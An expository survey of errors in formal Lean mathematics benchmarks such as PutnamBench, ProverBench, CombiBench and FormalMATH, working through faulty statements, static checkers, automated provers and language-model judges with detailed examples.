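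Two triangles show how much this matters. Triangle A has corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and lies in a coordinate plane. Triangle B has corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and is tilted.

| Way of measuring | Triangle A | Triangle B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary area | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Volume in three dimensions | 0 | 0 |
| Hausdorff measure on `Fin 3 → ℝ` | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Hausdorff measure on `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)` | 0.64 | 1.10 |

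The value 0.67 comes from a short calculation in the plane of triangle B. The points in that plane within distance 1 of a given point form a regular hexagon with diameter 2 and ordinary area 3√3. The hexagon's Hausdorff measure is 2² = 4, so the Hausdorff measure of any region in the plane is its ordinary area times 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. Myers had guessed that the measure would equal the area of the triangle's largest shadow on the coordinate planes, which for triangle B would be 0.50. The exact value is different, but Myers's objection holds because the factor depends on the tilt of the triangle.

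The sum in 2013 A5 can contain positive and negative terms for triangles with different tilts. Scaling these terms by different factors may change the sum's sign, so the formal theorem was a different claim from the competition problem. The proof by averaging shadows does not carry over to it directly.

The type `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)` has the usual distance, so the Hausdorff measure is always 4/π times the ordinary area. This fixed positive factor does not affect the comparison of the sum with zero. In March 2025, eight months after Wieser's first message, Myers believed that PutnamBench still contained the version with the wrong distance.

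### Corrections from a prover

In March 2025 the best prover on PutnamBench had solved 8 of its 657 statements, so finding errors still depended on readers. This changed within a year. Logical Intelligence, which builds software verification tools, developed a prover called Aleph. It splits a problem into smaller lemmas, has language models try to prove them, and revises the plan when a proof fails.

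Logical Intelligence ran Aleph on PutnamBench several times, each time with a larger budget for the problems it had not yet solved. The company described the first run in *Aleph prover* and the second, which ended in December, in *Aleph prover* (2025). Updates followed in January (*Aleph prover*, 2026) and August (*Aleph prover*, 2026).

| Date of result | Spending limit per problem | Statements proved | Accepted corrections so far |
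|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $100 | 500 of 660 | none counted |
| December 2025 | $300 | 637 of 672 | 15 |
| January 2026 | $1,000 | 668 of 672 | 27 |
| August 2026 | a further $500 | 672 of 672 | 28 |

The total rose from 660 to 672 when the maintainers added the problems of the 2025 competition.

Aleph had both the Lean statement and the original English problem. When it found a mismatch between them during a proof, it proposed a correction. Employees of the company checked each correction by hand, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28. These checks matter because a prover that can change a theorem could make it easier to prove. For example, adding a hypothesis makes almost any theorem easier, but it is a correction only if the source problem implies the hypothesis.

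In an undated blog post, Logical Intelligence gives a lower number. It credits Aleph with counterexamples to 15 statements alongside the January score of 668, when 27 corrections had already been accepted. The company may have repeated the figure from December, or Aleph may have disproved only 15 of the 27 statements and found some other mismatch in the remaining 12. The company has not explained the difference, but the first explanation is more likely because the December figure was also 15.

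### One repair, line by line

Problem 1963 A6 is a version of the butterfly theorem. U and V are two points on an ellipse, and M is the midpoint of the chord between them. AB and CD are two other chords through M. The line UV meets the line AC at P and the line BD at Q. The task is to prove that M is also the midpoint of PQ.

A contributor to PutnamBench with the username logical-ivan, which suggests an employee of Logical Intelligence, made four changes to the Lean statement. The affected hypotheses, shortened, were these:

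```lean
-- before
(hM : M = midpoint ℝ U V)
(hQ : Collinear ℝ {P, B, D} ...)
-- after
(hMuv : M = midpoint ℝ U V)
(hAC : A ≠ C)
(hBD : B ≠ D)
(hQ : Collinear ℝ {Q, B, D} ...)
```

The first line only renames a hypothesis. Two hypotheses were called `hM`, and in Lean the later one hides the earlier one. The proof can still use the hidden hypothesis, so the renaming makes the statement easier to use but does not change what it claims.

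The last line should place Q on the line BD, but the translator had typed P instead. The old version therefore placed P on AC, BD and UV at once and left Q unconnected to BD.

If the chords AB and CD are different, no such P exists. By the butterfly theorem, M is the midpoint between the points where UV meets AC and BD, so if those points coincide, they coincide at M. The line AC would then pass through M and therefore also contain B, but a line cannot meet an ellipse in three points.

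The old hypotheses could therefore hold only if AB and CD were the same chord. Suppose they are, with C equal to B and D equal to A. Then P is M, and Q can be anywhere on the line UV. The conclusion that M is the midpoint of PQ fails for every Q except M.

The old statement was thus false if its other hypotheses allowed the two chords to coincide, and vacuous if they did not. The two new lines suggest that it was false, because they would have been unnecessary if another hypothesis already required the chords to differ. Such a hypothesis would have ruled out A and C being the same point, since both chords would then run from that point through M, and B and D would be the same point too.

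Even with the typing error fixed, the theorem needs the new conditions `A ≠ C` and `B ≠ D`. In Lean, three points are collinear whenever two of them are equal. If A = C and B = D, any point P would be "on the line AC" and any point Q "on the line BD", so the theorem would again be false. Readers of the English problem assume that a line AC requires two different points.

The same contributor repaired 1964 B4, which asks how many regions n great circles divide a sphere into if no three pass through one point. The old version did not require the circles to be different. The answer is n² − n + 2, which is 4 for two circles, but two copies of the same circle give only 2 regions.

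### Two statements that another prover refuted

Like Logical Intelligence, Li and colleagues found false statements in PutnamBench. Their system disproved two of the 672 statements with each of the four language models they tested. One was 2017 B3. The problem is to prove that if f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, and f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean conclusion was about `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2 because it applies functions before dividing.

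The value f(1) is the sum of the coefficients. If only finitely many of them are 1, the sum is a whole number. If infinitely many are 1, the sum diverges, and Mathlib defines it as 0 by default. Half of either value is rational, so the formal conclusion can never hold. Adding brackets to write `f (1/2)` fixes the statement.

Li and colleagues published this result in October 2026, two months after Aleph completed the benchmark. Since a false statement has no proof, the two systems cannot have worked on exactly the same 672 statements. Li and colleagues probably used a copy without some of the corrections.

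### What 28 of 672 measures

The 28 corrections affect 4.2% of the Lean statements. This figure is much lower than either team's error rate for ProofNet, but it counts only statements that one prover flagged during its work and that people then agreed to change. It excludes the errors that Lean users had repaired since July 2024 and any that remain, so it is not the error rate at release.

The remaining errors are probably weakened statements more often than false ones, because a weakened statement doesn't hold down the score the way an uncorrected false one does. Aleph had the English problems, so it could have detected weakened statements too, but it found its corrections while trying to prove the statements, not by separately comparing them with the English.

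The company's figures fit this explanation. Of the newly proved statements, 15 of 137 had needed a correction in the second run and 12 of 31 in the third. None of the 500 statements that Aleph proved in the first run had been changed, partly because the company left problems with changed statements out of that count. Even so, Aleph could prove these 500 cheaply and as written, so a statement that is too weak is most likely to be among them.

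### What a complete set of proofs shows

Aleph's result does show that none of the 672 statements, in the version Aleph proved, is false. No other benchmark discussed so far has this guarantee. If a future prover fails on one of these statements, the failure can't be explained by the statement being false.

A prover can get a perfect score even if some of the statements are unfaithful. If PutnamBench still contained the first version of 2013 A5, in which the areas were zero, Aleph would have proved that version and still scored 672 of 672. The same applies to a vacuous statement.

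During the discussion of 2013 A5, Myers wrote that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement without formalizing a solution. Formalizing a solution works as a check for people because they start from one they already know, so they notice if the formal statement makes a key step unnecessary or impossible. The 672 formal proofs do not give the same assurance, because an automated prover looks for any proof that Lean accepts, even one that avoids the intended difficulty.

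Someone would therefore have to read the proofs, as Poiroux et al. did for ProofNet. This would be much more work for PutnamBench, where Aleph's proofs average 924 lines and total about 620,000. It would make sense to start with the short proofs, the shortest of which has 7 lines. However, a short proof is only a hint that the statement may be unfaithful. GPT-4's proof of 1988 B1 has about ten lines, and that statement is faithful.

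Reading the statements would be more direct. PutnamBench's makers describe only one complete reading, a check by a second person before the release, which missed the faults in 2008 B5 and 2013 A5. In March 2025, Tsoukalas wanted to have a language model search all the statements for errors but had not found the time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their automated checkers on five benchmarks, but not on PutnamBench.

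## Automated checks on five benchmarks, with ProverBench and CombiBench as examples

The five benchmarks are miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, ProverBench and CombiBench, which together contain 6,844 problems. To search that many statements, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote twelve static checkers, programs that look for known hazards in a formal statement without a proof of it. They ran the checkers on 13 releases of the five benchmarks and got 4,833 findings, 398 of which they count as mechanically certified faults. *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, an earlier paper by two members of the team, Ammanamanchi and Bhat, had argued from examples alone that formal benchmarks contain faults.

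### One check, step by step

Most of the checkers look for operations to which Lean assigns a default value, such as subtraction on natural numbers, which stops at zero. Suppose a statement contains `n - 1`. The subtraction checker works as follows:

1. It goes through the statement after Lean has worked out the type of each part, and finds a subtraction on natural numbers. The same minus sign between two real numbers would be harmless.
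2. It forms the condition under which the subtraction has its ordinary meaning, which here is 1 ≤ n.
3. It tries to prove this condition with three standard Lean commands. `assumption` looks for the condition among the statement's hypotheses, `simp` applies simplification rules, and `omega` does linear arithmetic on whole numbers.
4. If all three commands fail, it reports the subtraction.

If the statement assumes 0 < n, `omega` derives 1 ≤ n and the checker reports nothing. A simple text search for `1 ≤ n` would have raised a false alarm. The other arithmetic checkers work the same way with different conditions, such as a nonzero divisor or a nonnegative number under a square root.

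The team estimates that the three commands can prove about 60% of the conditions that hold, so many safe operations still produce a warning. For example, n² − n is never negative for natural numbers, but `omega` cannot prove n ≤ n² because the inequality is not linear. The commands can also miss a guarantee that is part of a type, such as a type that contains only positive real numbers.

### Counterexamples, contradictions and axioms

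Three other checkers look for statements that are broken outright. The counterexample checker substitutes concrete values, such as the integers from −10 to 10 or short lists, and has Lean compute whether the hypotheses and the conclusion hold. Values that satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion disprove the statement. Like the sample-value tests on ProofNet, it rarely works for abstract statements.

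The vacuity checker uses `omega` and `simp` to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. It succeeds if a statement assumes both x < 0 and x > 0, but it can miss contradictions that take more than routine steps to reach.

The third checker reports every axiom declared in a benchmark file. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so any prover working on the file can cite it. A declared axiom is weaker evidence of a fault than a counterexample or a contradiction, since the axiom may be true. The team's example of a suspicious axiom is that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is correct, because adding 1 to the left side gives 1/(1 + a), which is positive. The axiom might give a prover part of a solution, but it can't make false theorems provable.

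### What the 4,833 findings count

| Benchmark | Releases | Statements, with copies | Findings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These totals count many problems more than once. One FormalMATH release is a subset of the other, and the seven miniF2F releases are all versions of the same benchmark. Two of the seven contain identical statements and differ only in how they split them into training and test sets. Counting only the full FormalMATH, the original ProofNet and the current version of Kaiyu Yang's widely used miniF2F port leaves 3,915 findings and 361 certified faults.

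A finding is only a warning, so a benchmark with more findings is not necessarily worse. Yang's port had 79 findings and 13 certified faults in November 2023. After later repairs to its statements, it had 135 findings but 6 certified faults. The two miniF2F releases with the most findings, 193 and 181, are the corrected ones from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. More complete translations may produce more findings because they keep more of the original problem's divisions and square roots, each of which can trigger a warning.

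The 398 certified faults also need careful interpretation. Half of them (199) are axioms in ProverBench, 79 are counterexamples, and most of the remaining 120 are presumably contradictory hypotheses.

### ProverBench: axioms and false source problems

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released ProverBench in April 2025 with its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Fifteen of the 325 problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, and the other 310 come from textbooks and tutorials. In *ProverBench*, on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's report described no quality control, and other users began to read the statements.

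Alex Meiburg noticed that roughly a third of the files contained axioms. That fits the checker's count of 199 if these files have about two axioms each. One of them contains these lines:

```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

A second axiom sets T(0, 1) to −5, and the task is to prove that T(x, y) is always 3x − 5y. The source problem is about one linear function with these two values, but in the Lean file each axiom applies to every linear function on pairs of integers. The zero function is linear, so the first axiom implies 0 = 3. Eric Wieser posted a one-line proof of this contradiction, which a prover can use to prove any theorem in the file.

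Thomas Zhu suggested that some of the axioms came from problems with parts (a) and (b), where the translator states (a) as an axiom and then asks for a proof of (b). Sabbir Rahman replied that a hypothesis would serve the same purpose. It would also be safer, because a hypothesis that T(1, 0) = 3 limits the theorem to functions with that value, while under the axiom, every function has it.

#### Three problems in a row

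Niels Voss opened three consecutive number theory problems and found a fault in each.

The first problem is to prove that any real number α has infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q with |α − p/q| < 1/q². The English version is already false, because when α is −2, the left side is always greater than 2 and the right side is at most 1. The Lean version also doesn't require the pairs to be different, so if one pair works, a prover could use it repeatedly.

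The second problem says that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. The Lean statement introduces the name z for this sum inside a hypothesis, then uses z outside it, where z is undefined. Lean's `autoImplicit` option then makes z an arbitrary number. Voss disproved the statement by setting every other variable to 1 and z to 3, since 4 − 1 divides 3. Meiburg found the same kind of mistake in a statement about the derivative of eˣ at x = e. The statement never defines e, so e can be any real number, but the theorem is still true for all of them.

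The third problem is about the product N of the numbers k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. It says that dividing N by p leaves remainder 4 if p is 3 more than a multiple of 4, and remainder 0 if p is 1 more than a multiple of 4. The Lean version claims remainder 0 for every prime that is not 3 more than a multiple of 4. Voss noticed that this includes p = 2, for which the claim is false. There is another fault that nobody in the discussion mentioned, in the line that defines N:

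```lean
let N := (range (p - 1)).prod (λ k => k^2 + 1)
```

In Lean, `range (p - 1)` contains the numbers from 0 to p − 2. For p = 7, the intended product is 2 · 5 · 10 · 17 · 26 · 37, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7. The Lean product is 1 · 2 · 5 · 10 · 17 · 26, which leaves remainder 2. The statement would therefore still be false if p = 2 were excluded. The source problem is also wrong for p = 3, because division by 3 cannot leave remainder 4.

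One of the twelve static checkers reports ranges that start at zero, but only as a note for a human reader, because such ranges are often intentional.

Rute suspected a different mistake in a calculus problem. Its English version has an indefinite integral with "+ C". In the Lean version, the integral is a single number and C is a variable, so the theorem claims that this number equals the right-hand side for every value of C.

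#### A Pell equation with its variables swapped

Another ProverBench problem concerns the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its English text gives the general integer solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

To check this, replace y by u + 2x:

x² + (u + 2x)² − 1 = 4x(u + 2x)

This simplifies to the Pell equation u² − 3x² = 1. Its solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so the English text swaps x and u. For n = 1, the correct formula gives u = 2, x = 1 and y = 4, which makes both sides of the original equation 16. The printed formula gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

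Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose swapping the two variables. That corrects the main error but still doesn't give every integer solution. For example, x = 1 and y = 0 solve the equation with u = −2, but −2 + √3 is negative, so it cannot be a power of 2 + √3. The complete solution is u + x√3 = ±(2 + √3)ⁿ, where n may also be negative.

The Lean statement also omits the condition u = y − 2x and states the formula for every n instead of for some n. Taking x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 reduces it to 0 = 1. A faithful translation would have been false as well, so comparing the Lean code with the English would not have been enough to repair this problem.

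### CombiBench: careful work and long definitions

CombiBench is a set of 100 combinatorics problems, 36 of them from the IMO. People wrote its formal statements, unlike most of those in FormalMATH. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CombiBench* that the writers were five doctoral students and one master's student, each with over a year of experience in Lean. Most problems took more than half an hour to formalize. Almost every IMO-level problem took over three hours, and some took more than eight.

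One reason is that Mathlib has little combinatorics, so the team had to define many concepts itself. The longest statement is 67 lines long. Every new definition is another chance for the translator to make a mistake, and the reviewer has to check it without the support of a well-tested library.

Liu (2025) announced CombiBench in April 2025 in a Lean forum thread titled *CombiBench*. Within six hours, Bhavik Mehta had looked at three problems and found obvious mistakes in two. Zhengying Liu, another member of the team, answered that at least two people had reviewed each problem before the release. Mehta would not say where the mistakes were, because that would be unpaid work for an AI company.

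Joseph Myers then found three IMO problems that used the wrong distance, the same error he had noticed in PutnamBench's 2013 A5. In problem 4 from 2018, two players take turns placing stones on a 20 × 20 grid of points. The first player may not have two stones at distance √5 from each other, and the problem is to find how many stones she can be sure of placing, which is 100. But the formal statement uses the type `ℝ × ℝ`, where Mathlib takes the distance to be the larger of the two coordinate differences. Between grid points, that is always a whole number, so the rule would never forbid a move and she could fill half the grid with 200 stones.

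#### Every sequence has period 0

Problem C6 from the 2011 IMO Shortlist, a list of candidate problems for the competition, is about an infinite periodic sequence W of the letters a and b. The smallest period of W is greater than 2ⁿ for a given positive integer n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if the four words Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The problem is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

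An early CombiBench version expressed the condition that N is the smallest period like this:

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypothesis requires that W not repeat after N′ letters for any N′ smaller than N. Since N′ is a natural number, this includes 0. Shifting a sequence by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so every sequence has period 0. Because n is at least 1, N is at least 3, so 0 is smaller than N. The hypothesis is therefore false for every W, and the statement is vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a short proof in which they derive the contradiction without mentioning ubiquitous words. Adding the condition 0 < N′ fixes the statement.

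This mistake is hard to see because mathematicians take a period to be positive without saying so. The vacuity checker would probably miss it too, because reaching the contradiction requires setting N′ = 0, which neither linear arithmetic nor simplification normally does.

#### 997 points that may coincide

The problem about 997 points in the plane, mentioned earlier, is problem 2 from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. Every two points are joined by a segment whose midpoint is colored red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first CombiBench version was false because it allowed all the points to coincide.

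The correction also removed a second fault. The first version formed midpoints for all pairs, including the pair of a point with itself, so each of the 997 points counted as red. If the team had only required the points to be different, the smallest possible number of red points would have been 1,993, which occurs when the points are equally spaced on a line. The statement required only 1,991, so it would have been true but slightly weaker than it should be, and a search for counterexamples could not have found the fault.

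Liu's team has corrected both statements. In the copy of CombiBench that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined, the checkers certified one fault among 78 findings.

### How much the checkers miss

ProofNet gives some idea of how many errors the static checkers miss, because other researchers have audited it more fully. The static checkers ran on the 371 original statements in the Lean 4 port distributed with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. According to Mei and Douglas, the verdicts in *Ground False* apply to 367 of the original statements in a newer port, for Lean 4.28. The results can be roughly compared as long as the newer port did not change the mathematics.

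The fuller audit classified 104 statements as false. The checkers disproved only 5 statements, so they failed to disprove at least 99 of the 104, or about 95%. Including ordinary warnings, the checkers produced 82 findings. Even if each one pointed to a different faulty statement, they would cover at most 40% of the 204 statements that the fuller audit judged unfaithful.

ProofNet is hard for these tools because so much of it is abstract algebra and topology. They probably miss a smaller share of the errors in school-level arithmetic problems. Even so, a benchmark with few certified faults may contain many errors.

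### Language models as reviewers

Static checkers don't use the English problem, so they can't determine whether a formal statement expresses it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models can. They collected 92 problems from FormalMATH, ProofNet, ProverBench and CombiBench whose correct verdicts they knew from user reports or from differences between older and corrected versions.

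The models checked for one category of fault at a time. The six categories were errors in the English problem, wrong or missing conditions, mistranslation, the wrong number system, the wrong mathematical concept, and errors in quantifiers or indexing. For each category, a model received the English problem, the Lean statement, a definition of the category and three worked examples, and answered yes or no. Each model gave 552 answers.

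| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.87 | $13.71 |
| Gemini Flash, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.85 | $8.38 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.91 | $6.86 |
| Gemini Flash, without reasoning | 0.28 | 0.80 | $0.48 |

Recall is the share of real faults that a model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. The models with reasoning, which work through a problem at length before they answer, missed only about one fault in eight, but roughly seven in ten of their reports were wrong. The published figures imply that only about 85 of the 552 cases involved a real fault. Always answering that there was no fault would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the most accurate model.

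For a first screening, high recall matters more than accuracy. The test also understates how well the models find faults, because a report counts as wrong if the statement is faulty but the fault belongs to another category. The categories overlap. The instructions classify truncating division as a wrong number system, but one of the worked examples classifies the same mistake as a wrong mathematical concept.

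Mistranslation was the hardest category for the models. It includes wrong logical connectives, contradictory premises and goals that differ from the original. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the models with reasoning scored 0.15 to 0.18 on mistranslation, but about 0.5 on wrong or missing conditions and 0.54 to 0.57 on wrong concepts. According to the team, detecting mistranslation takes a deeper understanding of the problem, while a missing condition is often visible on the page. Part of the gap may be statistical, because rare faults give lower scores on this scale and the team does not say how many of each kind there were.

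The main obstacle is the time a Lean expert would need to sort out the false reports, rather than the cost of the models. A review of all 5,560 FormalMATH statements would cost about $30 with Gemini Flash without reasoning, or about $830 with Sonnet 4.5 and reasoning.

The team also used language models for the easier job of deciding whether a static checker's warning was justified. In a sample of 55 ProverBench warnings, 42 were justified. GPT-5.2 judged 82% of the sample correctly, only slightly better than the 76% it would have scored by accepting every warning. It wrongly dismissed 7 of the 42 justified warnings.

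The team then used GPT-5.2 to filter a larger set of 427 ProverBench warnings down to 277, and reports that the filter kept every known true fault. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 7 wrong dismissals, since both sets come from the same benchmark. The main results also list only 370 findings for ProverBench, not 427, perhaps because the checkers changed between the two counts.

### Adding numerical tests to AI judges

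In October 2026 Mei and Douglas compared newer models with mechanical checks on 1,810 pairs of English and formal statements from ProofNet and three other collections. One consists of 471 formulas from the team's own project to translate a reference work on special functions, such as the gamma function, into Lean. Another is *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level problems. The last is a set of 621 statements from research projects, which has no verdicts to compare with.

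The method rejects a statement if it fails any of several checks. One language model compares the Lean code directly with the English. A second model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing any comments, and a judge compares the result with the original. A numerical check turns the statement into a Python computation where possible and tests it at sample points.

The vacuity check applies to statements that already have a proof. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The short proof of the CombiBench problem about periodic sequences would fail this test.

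In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of accepted statements that were labeled incorrect. The second is the share of correct statements that the method rejected.

| Method | Special functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% | about $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% | $0.04 |
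| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% | $0.02 |

The combined checks missed the fewest errors on all three collections, but they rejected many more statements labeled correct. Judging 16 statements in one request cut GPT-5.5's cost by about two thirds but raised its error rate on special functions from 15.7% to 22.2%.

These rates depend on the accuracy of the labels. The labels for *Beyond Compilation* come from GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.5 was partly measured against its predecessor's judgments. The special-function collection favors the combined method because the team's own numerical and vacuity checks originally found 76 of its incorrect statements. ProofNet is the fairest test of the three, and the combined method's advantage over GPT-5.5 is smaller there.

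Human labels also contain errors. *SemantEq* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing formal statements with each other, rechecked the pairs that people had labeled "equivalent" in a test set built on ProofNet and changed 102 of these labels to "not equivalent". The tool's results prompted 88 of the changes, though a person made every final decision. The paper did not recheck the pairs originally labeled "not equivalent".

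The most useful result of Mei and Douglas's comparison may be that the numerical check was reliable when it applied. On ProofNet it flagged 85 statements, and *Ground False* had judged every one of them unfaithful. On *Beyond Compilation* it flagged 41 statements that were labeled correct, and expert review found a defect in each. Most of these defects were in the English source. Such errors are common enough that the *Beyond Compilation* release includes a list of 18 problematic statements. According to one, rotating a vector by an angle θ produces a vector at angle θ to the first. That is wrong for a three-quarter turn, after which the angle between the two vectors is 90 degrees.

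One of the 41 statements concerns a function f that is differentiable on and around the unit disk in the complex plane, with f(0) ≠ 0. It says that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − (the Taylor polynomial of f up to degree m) / f(0)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disk. The numerical check tried f(z) = eᶻ with m = 1. The polynomial is then 1 + z, so the left side is |z| and the right side is C|z|². For any fixed C, the inequality fails once z is close enough to 0. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 had both called the Lean version faithful, and they were right, since it reproduces the false English claim exactly.

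## FormalMATH: 5,560 statements written by language models and checked by people

FormalMATH is the largest of the five benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched. Language models wrote its 5,560 Lean statements, which range from high-school olympiad problems to undergraduate mathematics. Before the release, its makers filtered the statements by using AI judges and by trying to disprove them, then had 12 experts read those that passed. The experts rejected 28% of what they read, and later checks found 141 certified faults in the published benchmark.

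### The production line

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) started with about 25,600 problems in English from seven collections. Where a problem asks for an answer, its English text ends with a line such as "Prove that the answer is: 14", so the Lean statement can include the answer.

To build models that could translate the problems into Lean, the team had a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 produce translations, kept the ones that compiled, and trained smaller models on the resulting 9,260 pairs. The compiler was the only filter, so the training data could include statements that compiled but had the wrong meaning. Each trained model then wrote several candidate statements per problem, and the compiler rejected the ones that didn't compile.

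Next, Yu and colleagues prompted five general-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate each Lean statement back into English, compare the translation with the source problem, and answer True or False. They kept a statement only if every model answered True. They write that the models reasoned step by step, but they also instructed the models to output only True or False. A model that doesn't reason before it answers would have had nowhere to write the translation.

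A prover then tried to disprove each remaining statement, and the experts read the rest.

| Stage | Share left | Approximate number left |
|---|---|---|
| Source problems | 100% | 25,600 |
| Compiler | 92.4% | 23,600 |
| Unanimous AI judges | 31.7% | 8,100 |
| Attempted disproof | 30.1% | 7,700 |
| Experts | 21.7% | 5,560 |

All the numbers in the last column except the final one are estimates based on the sizes of the seven collections, assuming that the percentages refer to source problems. That assumption is consistent with 5,560 being 21.7% of the total.

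The table gives 31.7% as the share of statements left by the AI judges, whereas Yu and colleagues give 32.7%. Their figure is probably a typing error, because they also write that the judges removed 60.7 points from 92.4%, which leaves 31.7%. The attempted disproofs then removed 1.6 points and left 30.1%, which also fits 31.7%.

The filters changed the mix of problems as well as their number. About 25% of the olympiad problems reached the benchmark, but only 9% of the undergraduate ones did. The filters kept 46 of the 2,830 problems in DEMIMATH, a collection of analysis exercises. They probably removed some faithful statements, since one judge's mistake was enough to reject a statement.

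### What 72.09% measures

The abstract describes the method as "retaining 72.09% of statements before manual verification", which seems to mean that the automated stages kept 72.09% of the drafts and passed them to the experts. The introduction gives 72.09% as the accuracy before manual review, which suggests that the figure measures something else.

The 72.09% figure is the share of statements that passed the human check, out of those that had already passed every automated stage. In the body of the paper, Yu and colleagues list it as the "preservation rate" in their table about the human check and explain it as the fall from 30.1% to 21.7%. Dividing 21.7 by 30.1 gives 72.09%.

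If the automated stages had kept 72.09% of the drafts, the figure would measure only how much they discarded, and the error rate of the remaining statements would be unknown. The experts would have received about 18,400 statements and would have had to reject 70% of them to reach 5,560.

On the correct reading, the experts rejected 27.9% of the statements they received, or about 2,150 of 7,700. If their rejections were right, more than a quarter of the statements that had compiled, passed all the AI judges and survived an attempted disproof were still unfaithful. Without the human check, the benchmark would have had at least that error rate.

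The result also suggests that the AI judges made many of the same mistakes. They accepted about 2,550 statements that the prover or the experts later rejected. If the judges saw one draft per problem, there were at most about 18,000 faulty drafts, so the five judges together accepted at least 14% of them. If the judges erred independently, each would have to accept about two thirds of the faulty statements it saw to reach 14%. It is more likely that they tended to miss the same errors. For example, a model translating `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` back into English will write the same formula as the source problem, even though Lean's subtraction may give the formula a different value.

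The error rate of the published benchmark depends on how many faulty statements the experts missed, so neither reading gives it. If they caught 90% of the faulty statements they read, about 240 remain, or 4% of the benchmark. If they caught 75%, about 720 remain, or 13%.

### What the negation test can catch

To disprove a statement, Yu and colleagues wrote its logical negation and used a prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to try to prove the negation. Most benchmark statements have the form "for every x that satisfies the hypotheses, the conclusion holds", so the negation is "some x satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion". In the paper's example, the Lean statement is that the numbers greater than 1 with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15. The prover disproves it by examining the case n = 7.

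The test removed 1.6% of the total, or about 400 statements. That is about 5% of the statements that reached this stage.

Trying to prove the negation can't detect a weakened statement or a true statement about something else, because both are true and their negations have no proof. It also can't detect a vacuous statement, because proving the negation would require an x that satisfies the hypotheses, and none exists.

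A false statement passes the test if the prover fails to disprove it, and provers were weak at the time. The strongest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in the paper proved 10.18% of the finished benchmark, and the best prover of any kind, Kimina-Prover, proved 16.46% with 32 attempts per problem. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translation into Lean, uses a more informative version of the test, in which a prover attempts both the statement and its negation and the outcome is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". By that standard, most of FormalMATH was inconclusive when it came out, so when Yu and colleagues call the statements "formally verified", they cannot mean that each one had a proof.

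*ProofPatch* (2026) also finds that disproofs are reliable but rare. It compares evidence checked by Lean's kernel with an AI judge's verdicts on about 1,500 statements. The kernel evidence showed that 47 statements were false or contradictory, and about 45 of those were unfaithful according to the labels. This was only about 5% of all the unfaithful statements, whereas the AI judge found 87% of them and flagged 906 statements in total. Letting the kernel evidence overrule the judge changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

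Those few cases can still matter, because AI judges may miss them. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that translates mathematical literature into Lean, reports a contradictory statement in the algebra benchmark FATE-H, found during an attempt to prove it. GPT-5.2 Pro and the other models used as judges had not flagged the statement.

### Questions on the Lean forum

Yu (2025), in *FormalMATH Benchmarking Formal Mathematical Reasoning of LLM*, announced the benchmark on the Lean forum on 9 May 2025. About five hours later, Jason Rute replied that a benchmark produced in this way probably contained many mistakes. He had already found one, in what he thought was the fourth problem he checked. If 2.5% of the statements were faulty, the chance of finding a fault in the first four would be only about one in ten. Rute may have been lucky or picked problems that looked suspicious, so this is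 only weak evidence that the rate is higher. He also asked whether the team really meant all 5,560 problems for benchmarking, since many training sets are smaller.

That evening Joseph Myers asked for details of the human check:

- How much Lean experience did the 12 experts have?
- What instructions did they receive, and did these include a list of common errors such as natural-number subtraction?
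- How many people checked each statement, and how many errors did they find?
- When several people checked the same statement, how many of them noticed each error?
- Could the team use such data to estimate how many similar errors remained?

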